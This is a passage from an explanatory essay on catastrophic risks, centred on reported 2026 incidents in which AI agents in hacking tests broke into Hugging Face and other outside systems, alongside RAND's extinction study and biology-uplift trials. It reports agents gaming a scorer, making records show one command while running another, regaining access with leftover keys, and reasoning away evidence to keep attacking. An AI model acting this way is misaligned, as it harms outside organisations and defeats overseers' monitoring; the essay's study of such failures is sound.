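Scientists are also divided. In June 2026 the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte warned of geoengineering's planetary risks in *‘Termination shock’*, an article in the Guardian. SRM360 argued the same year that the risks of stopping geoengineering might be manageable, but agreed that a sudden and lasting stop would be dangerous. Researchers at a 2023 workshop organised by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought that reflecting sunlight could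 either increase or reduce global catastrophic risk, and that too much was uncertain for a complete assessment.

Small experiments could answer some chemical questions, such as how particles grow and whether they damage ozone, but not how governments would behave during 50 years of cooling. National and state bans are also limited. Florida, for example, can prosecute someone who releases particles there, but it cannot keep out particles that another country releases over the Pacific.

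## The AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

Mirror bacteria and large-scale aerosol cooling remain untried, but AI has now produced real incidents to examine. In the summer of 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that during tests of hacking ability their AI agents had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations that nobody had intended them to attack. Developers run these tests to learn how much damage a model could do if misused, and they switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability.

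### The attack on Hugging Face

In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed during the incident were among these 198.

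OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they shared a service for installing software. In early July, an agent that had judged its task impossible used the service to leave a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

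The agents found login credentials that were publicly visible online and used them with previously unknown security flaws to get deeper into Hugging Face's systems. In a longer technical report, OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face servers on which the agents ran commands and four private code repositories that they downloaded. The attack slowed on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research computers, and by 19 July they had full administrator control of one cluster.

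METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the hidden code for any task, so they didn't need to steal the answers. They had also read the published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent got its code and fail any that had cheated. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and looked for clues at Hugging Face.

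Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60 were mainly interested in it, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions in its account. Which motive was more common matters little for judging the danger, because agents with either motive were trying to pass a test by means its designers had ruled out.

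In the working notes that models write before they act, many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

These findings about motives are less certain than the counts. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, and it could remove confidential details from the report. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, most of them close to ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, so they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents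 it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins. The company later found a fourth, and in September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic explained that the same outside partner had built the test in all four cases. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet.

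In the most serious case, a version called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another version, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

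An internal research model behaved somewhat better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped attacking when it realised its mistake. That may have been luck, since the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Anthropic has studied the fourth case less closely. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and began when the model could not abort its task.

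In July Anthropic thought these intrusions were mostly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real. The model then acknowledged more risk of real harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

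Anthropic called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Recklessness is easier to establish because it is visible in what the model did, whereas a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its actions. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

### How agents differ from pathogens and aerosols

The agents at OpenAI missed an easy way to pass because they were mistaken about the scorer. A virus or a cloud of droplets cannot make this kind of mistake, because neither interprets goals or predicts what people will do.

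Agents can also work towards a goal through steps that are useless in themselves. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with the software library, and a phone number to get the address. It first looked for money to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that the library had not blocked.

The OpenAI agents divided such work among themselves. One agent inherited the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others had experiments that would probably ruin the results of whichever agent ran them, so they recruited agents with little time left. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Coordination often broke down when agents overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause. But METR judged that they still reached milestones that a single agent of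 similar ability probably could not have reached.

Containing an AI agent requires different measures from containing a virus. A laboratory can test an air filter against a virus and expect the filter to keep working, because the virus will not look for a way around it. An agent that meets a barrier may look for another route and tell other agents what it found. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it erased a message board that agents had used since May. Within days, new agents found another way to leave messages.

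Because agents respond to information, they are also easier to influence than pathogens, which cannot be instructed to stop spreading. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. At OpenAI, one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request private data. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation. Developers can also retrain a model. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models.

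### From unintended goals to existential risk

The argument that AI could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe has four premises:

- Some AI systems will pursue goals that differ from what people intended.
- AI will become capable enough to defeat human attempts to stop it.
- People will rely on AI so heavily that it has wide access to important systems and is very costly to switch off.
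- People will fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

If all four hold, AI systems could take control permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Whether AI could also kill everyone depends on the physical means available to it, which RAND has studied separately. A system with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to gain access and resources and to avoid interruption, because these help it succeed, so the argument does not assume that AI would hate people.

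Common Dreams, a US news site, lists prominent people who have warned of such an outcome. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Sam Altman, who now leads OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

People who find each of the four premises plausible can still disagree widely about the conclusion. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four are true would be 41 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, it would be 6 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why it matters which premises the incidents support.

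### Evidence that training can produce unintended goals

Training rewards a system for what it does, whatever the reason. For example, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. A modern language model might learn to pursue high scores from the automated process that grades its work. As long as that process rewards what the developers want, the model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two.

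*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate them. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

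A version of the model from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The 9 percent is also troubling, because a developer who saw only that result would think the model quite honest.

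Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend when they averaged results from 14 coding tests about harmless matters of style, though its strength varied between tests. They also found that a version of another model, which others had trained to cheat on tests, shifted towards the grader's wishes by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The results for o3 show that further training can make a model give more weight to its score and less to what its developers want. They do not show how often released models behave this way, since those receive safety training.

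This fits what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents focused heavily on the scorer. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Anthropic tested the link more directly with a simplified copy of the incident. None of its eight ordinary models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but one it had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38 percent of runs.

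The premise about unintended goals therefore has strong support, at least for narrow goals such as passing a test. It is less clear that these goals would grow into a desire for control. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 were interested in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, often without knowing how these would help. That resembles the drive for resources that the argument predicts. But some agents volunteered to end their own runs to gather information for the rest, so they were not simply trying to survive. This is only partly reassuring, because the group could carry on without them.

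### How capable the agents were

OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and entered professionally defended systems. OpenAI called this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. For cyberattacks, critics of the loss-of-control argument can no longer object that AI could not do anything like this, as they usually did a few years ago.

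But the agents also wasted days on a check that did not exist, and METR never saw them find a general way past the scorer. Hugging Face expelled them within days. Governments could do far more than one company to stop a dangerous system, including shutting down data centres. The incidents show that AI has become more capable, but not that it could survive a determined effort to stop it.

### Reliance on AI

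The incidents provide the least evidence about reliance on AI. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could end the tests and lock away the main model. Doing so delayed its research, but no hospital or power station depended on that model. Switching off a system that ran part of the economy would be a much harder decision.

The investigation itself is an early example of relying on AI to check AI. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have AI read records too long for people to read in the time available. If developers can check AI only with more AI, a fault in the checking models could hide faults in other models.

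Anthropic found a version of this problem in one of its own AI monitors. When tested on the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. After Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### Failure to correct the problem in time

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. A team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that it did not need to stop. The test resumed in July after an outage, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI discovered the full problem only after an alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, without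 knowing who was responsible.

Anthropic was slower in one respect, because it didn't find its fourth case, which happened in January, until August. It also admitted that it had made a mistake in training Mythos 5 by removing exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It had removed them partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks the removal probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Pressure to release a convenient product can therefore make it harder to correct problems, even at a company that is looking for them.

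Both companies eventually corrected course. OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to more tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic's newer models behave better in simulations, though they still take harmful actions at rates the company considers concerning.

The hardest version of the problem, in which AI systems actively try to prevent correction, remains mostly untested. At OpenAI, agents learned to make the record show one command while they ran another, and METR found this in about 7 percent of the records. The agents did this in small, obvious experiments, and their notes showed that the aim was to fool the automated scorer, although the same technique could also fool an investigator. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive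 people, such as misleading descriptions of malicious code sent to Hugging Face.

### The sceptical reading

Sceptics think the incidents are evidence of careless testing more than of dangerous AI. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos saw the OpenAI case as a failure of containment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases, that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. OpenAI called its own incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

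Misconfiguration cannot explain every incident, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The Decoder reported that METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Stronger access controls would have stopped many of these agents, but the argument for existential risk is about what agents try to do when they have access.

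Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* relays critics' suspicion that the disclosures were marketing, and the objection that neither company's models would have hacked anything without prompting. The suspicion is weak in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The objection about prompting is stronger, because both companies had told their models to hack something. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how an agent would behave when doing ordinary office work.

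The damage was also limited. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and the Python library removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Some of the models tried to stop. Breaking into a system to finish a task is dangerous, but it is not evidence that an agent is seeking power. The OpenAI case is harder to dismiss because the agents coordinated and tampered with records, though they too were trying to pass a test.

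To take over, AI systems would need to pursue a goal that outlasted any one task, keep running where their operators could not find or stop them, secure their own computing power, and hold out against people for years. OpenAI's agents showed a weak form of the persistence this would require. On 19 July, agents running a different model found digital keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The agents still depended entirely on OpenAI's computers and electricity.

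METR did not investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because the scope it had agreed with OpenAI left out both questions. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent METR investigation of its own cases, with access to records from outside the periods of the incidents.

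## RAND's study of extinction by AI through other technologies

An AI system that escaped human control would still need physical means to kill people, and the means that worry analysts most come from other fields. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They did not examine why an AI might try.

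The RAND team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained the hypothesis in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, reasoning that people are so numerous, adaptable and spread out that some would probably survive anything an AI could do to them. The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation did not qualify.

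The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that only might kill everyone would not disprove it. A more capable AI might also find methods the team did not consider. The study is therefore most useful for its account of the obstacles an AI would face.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not cover all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

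The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways the RAND team thought AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or an AI could take control of the weapons without authorisation. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction, though a full nuclear war could still kill billions. It also recognised that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction might follow later.

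### Pathogens

Vermeer and colleagues could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. Vermeer thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them worldwide. The main obstacle to extinction is that some people would survive. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimated that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million.

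Several diseases together would kill fewer people than multiplying their death rates implies. If three diseases each killed 99 percent of people, and surviving one had no bearing on surviving the others, only 8,000 people would remain. But people on a remote island might escape all three because they are isolated. Other communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way. By then many of the people who ran power stations and data centres would be dead, so the AI would probably stop working unless robots had replaced those workers.

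Isolation would give less protection against mirror bacteria, which might survive outside human hosts.

### Greenhouse gases

The team did not think AI could cause extinction by speeding up warming from carbon dioxide, because people could move to cooler places, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

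The gas-release scenario came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. The team called the scenario "a potential falsification", but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental. Any group able to make and release that much gas would pose the same threat, with or without AI.

The emissions would also be hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. RAND's scenario would need more than ten thousand times that amount. Governments would probably notice, but they would still have to stop whoever controlled the factories.

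RAND uses the term "malicious geoengineering" for deliberately heating the planet to kill people. Aerosol cooling is meant to protect people from warming, and the two have little in common apart from their global reach. RAND's scenario therefore adds little to the case for treating ordinary climate intervention as an existential risk.

### The four abilities an AI would need

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

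- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer considered it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Developments since May 2025 are most relevant to AI's ability to deceive. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to disguise their commands from an automated scorer. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was somewhat better at covert action than its predecessors, but did not think this raised the overall risk. Hiding a huge chemical industry from every government would still be far harder than fooling a scorer.

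AI agents have made some progress towards control of physical systems, because they have now broken into professionally defended computer networks, and many factories and utilities depend on such networks. But none of the agents in those incidents took over a factory or laboratory, or showed a desire to kill people. A person could give an AI that objective, however, so its absence from today's models is only partly reassuring.

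AI's dependence on people has changed the least. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, all of which still require human workers, so an AI that killed the people who maintained it would soon shut down. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its senior researchers, who work mostly on computers.

### What could happen after a loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these risks, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million people. The Observatory argued that an AI that had taken control could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

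This objection weakens the two main obstacles to extinction that RAND identified. An isolated community might outlast a pandemic, but it would be less likely to survive an AI ruler with centuries to find it. The AI could also keep people alive to run the power stations until machines could do the work. If nobody could stop the AI, it would have less need to hide a dangerous project.

RAND's claim that extinction would have to be intentional is also more doubtful if an AI has unlimited time. People have driven many species extinct without meaning to, often by taking over their habitat. An AI in permanent control might do the same to humans while pursuing some other goal. The claim is more convincing for the three means RAND studied, because each would take a sustained effort.

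The Rotterdam example shows that killing a small share of a population can bring a surrender, but not that control would last. German troops had already overrun much of the Netherlands, and the occupation ended five years later because other countries kept fighting. An AI would have to subdue those countries too, but if it did, nobody outside its control would be left to liberate them.

One commenter on the essay accused the Observatory of changing the terms of the argument, since losing control of AI would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. Others wanted a concrete example of how an AI might succeed. Both complaints are fair, because the essay assumes the takeover that sceptics doubt. But RAND's study does not settle whether such a takeover could happen either. It gives good reasons to doubt that AI could exterminate humanity quickly with known technologies, but covers much less of what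 could happen under permanent AI rule.

Such rule could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND has since worked with Moon, the mathematician on the extinction study, to model how people might gradually lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own goals. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warned that people might experience the loss as a convenience, because decisions would seem easier while AI increasingly shaped their options. If the loss were permanent, the existential risk could be high even if the chance of extinction were low.

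### How much AI helps novices with biology

Even if an AI could not carry out any of RAND's scenarios, it might still help a person with part of one. Most of the evidence concerns biology, where a lack of expertise has stopped some attackers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed.

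AI helps novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several leading AI models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that both groups answered.

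The comparison with experts is weakened by its reliance on ten novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not getting the best help the models could give.

In a laboratory trial, by contrast, AI made no measurable difference to the main result, which was how many novices completed three core tasks. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use AI and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. The AI models had no safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks, including the core three, that represented stages of work with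 viruses, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

There were some signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69 percent of them learned to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

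The trial's null result is weak evidence because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had assumed before the trial that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with a fourfold benefit in the laboratory, the size of benefit that Zhang and colleagues found for tasks done on computers.

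### Poor advice or poor laboratory skills

The usual explanation for this gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands, though the AI models also gave a lot of bad advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. On one task, 56 people with AI had seemed to get the planning right, but only 12 (21 percent) had succeeded. They found that only 29 of the 56 had followed a workable plan, so the success rate for the practical part could have been as high as 41 percent. The 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes.

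This makes the null result less reassuring about current AI. The practical obstacle remains, though, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. A novice may follow better advice incorrectly, and only another laboratory trial could show how much the newer models help.

SecureBio scientists have also warned against depending on that obstacle. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that some biological misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results partly support this, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder.

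### How much AI helps trained scientists

AI companies have run trials with more experienced people, usually in small numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with AI and some with only the internet. The institute listed no such trial for six other leading developers.

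In a later test of Claude Mythos Preview, people planning a virology procedure with the model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 11.6 for people using only the internet, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's results. The test covered only written plans, so it left out the stage at which most people in the laboratory trial failed.

In a defensive exercise with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using AI and asked them to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a specialist had beaten all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team attempted it that way.

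When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which teams included a specialist. Both exercises suggest that AI can make up for much of the specialist knowledge a trained biologist lacks, but neither shows that it can do the same for someone without scientific training.

Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Biology experts rated Mythos 5.1's helpfulness at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring subjects. None of the experts Anthropic consulted considered it equal to a world-leading specialist.

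Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how dangerous a model's abilities are. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic cannot say with full confidence whether its models have reached this threshold, so it treats them as if they have. A model reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not, but called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought the model could still increase a well-funded expert team's chances of success. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* objects that the judgement on Mythos 5.1 may depend on fewer than ten experts, including only three for chemical weapons.

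Bengio and colleagues left open whether AI would mainly help novices or experts. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 better supports the view that it mainly helps people with training, who can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. There are far fewer of these people than novices, but each needs less help to do serious harm.

### Possible cases of misuse

Anthropic has also looked for dangerous use of its models outside tests. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could have supported weapons development. None of the five involved Anthropic's most capable models. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that two of the cases concerned research to enhance dangerous viruses.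 Anthropic did not consider the cases evidence of an imminent biological threat, but warned that state-linked researchers were routinely evading its access controls.

The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz cautioned that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. In Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, he noted that the pathogens were existing public health threats and that armed forces also pay for research to protect their troops. Some of the researchers had disguised their location or used other people's accounts. They may have been hiding a secret project, or they may have wanted the best tools while working in countries where Anthropic blocks Claude.

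These users were scientists, which again suggests that the danger is not confined to novices. But national security specialists surveyed in 2026 thought the main danger was that AI would help less skilled people and states. Of the more than 100 specialists surveyed, 70 percent said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. Their opinion is a reason for concern, but it does not measure how much AI helps.

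### The safeguards developers switched on

Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It called this a precaution, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent two months later.

Anthropic went further with Mythos 5, releasing it to the public as Claude Fable 5 with filters that detect requests for advanced biological research and send them to a less capable model. Vetted scientists can apply for access to the full abilities. The company kept these safeguards for version 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that it still offers separate Fable models because of the danger of misuse.

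Filters may stop or delay many people, but someone refused by one model can try another. In one of the five cases, a group turned to a model with weaker safeguards when Claude would not help. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the 2025 models despite their safeguards. Anthropic also admitted that a determined state might have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5 without its protections, for example by stealing the model's files.

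The protections are also voluntary in the United States. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for reporting the five cases, but noted that no federal policy requires developers to test their models for serious biological risks. The lack of a testing requirement may matter more for specialised models trained on biological data. Researchers at several universities have warned that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments, Bettelheim and Owens report.

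### AI as a multiplier of other risks

RAND held ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other specialists responded to an imaginary pandemic. The pandemic began when an AI-generated virus escaped by accident, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, found that participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer".

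A multiplier matters more when the original risk is higher. If AI made an attack 1.4 times as likely, a risk of one in a million would rise to only 1.4 in a million, but a risk of 1 percent would rise to 1.4 percent. AI could also increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Nobody has measured that number or the original risk well enough to calculate a probability of catastrophe from the trials.

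There is now experimental evidence that AI helps with some of the work in biology. For nuclear weapons, the concern is that AI might mislead leaders or gain a role in launch decisions. The case that AI adds to the risk is weakest for the climate, because even RAND could not explain what AI would contribute to its worst climate scenario.

AI can also strengthen defences. The same ability that helped biologists plan how to protect a crop might help others develop vaccines or detect outbreaks, so more capable AI could lower some biological risks while raising others. Defenders have more money and can work openly, but an attacker may need to succeed only once, and vaccines take time to reach people.

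AI would still be a risk of its own even if nobody could use it to make a weapon, because a loss of control could end in permanent AI rule. Analysts therefore need to count AI both as a separate risk and as a contributor to other risks, without counting the same catastrophe twice in a forecast.

Vermeer opposed halting AI development, arguing that a halt would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits. That claim is too strong, since someone could value the benefits and still accept a delay to make extinction less likely. Vermeer also proposed reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic monitoring. These proposals are easier to accept because they would help whether the threat came from an AI, a state or a terrorist group, but they would do little to prevent a gradual loss of human agency.

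## Forecasts that put the risks on one scale

RAND's researchers asked whether AI could cause extinction but did not estimate how likely that was. Others have tried to estimate the probabilities of several dangers together, so that governments and funders can compare them. The most thorough attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It published the results in 2023.

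### How the tournament worked

Of the tournament's 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics over a year or two. The other 80 were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams that debated the questions and wrote up their best arguments. They could revise their figures as they went, and the organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

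In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. That threshold is close to the few thousand survivors that Vermeer thought would be enough for the species to recover.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for distant events. Each participant also guessed what the others would forecast, and the best guessers earned more. People who did well at this gave lower estimates of every risk. This might mean better forecasters worry less, but Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, suggests that the superforecasters won mainly by predicting one another, as they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

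The organisers feared that debating engineered diseases might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about pathogens only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 14 biology experts took part, eight of them graduate students, and that only seven answered the final survey.

The experts were not a representative sample. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it, about 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement. About half the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually worried to begin with.

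### The estimates, and Ord's beside them

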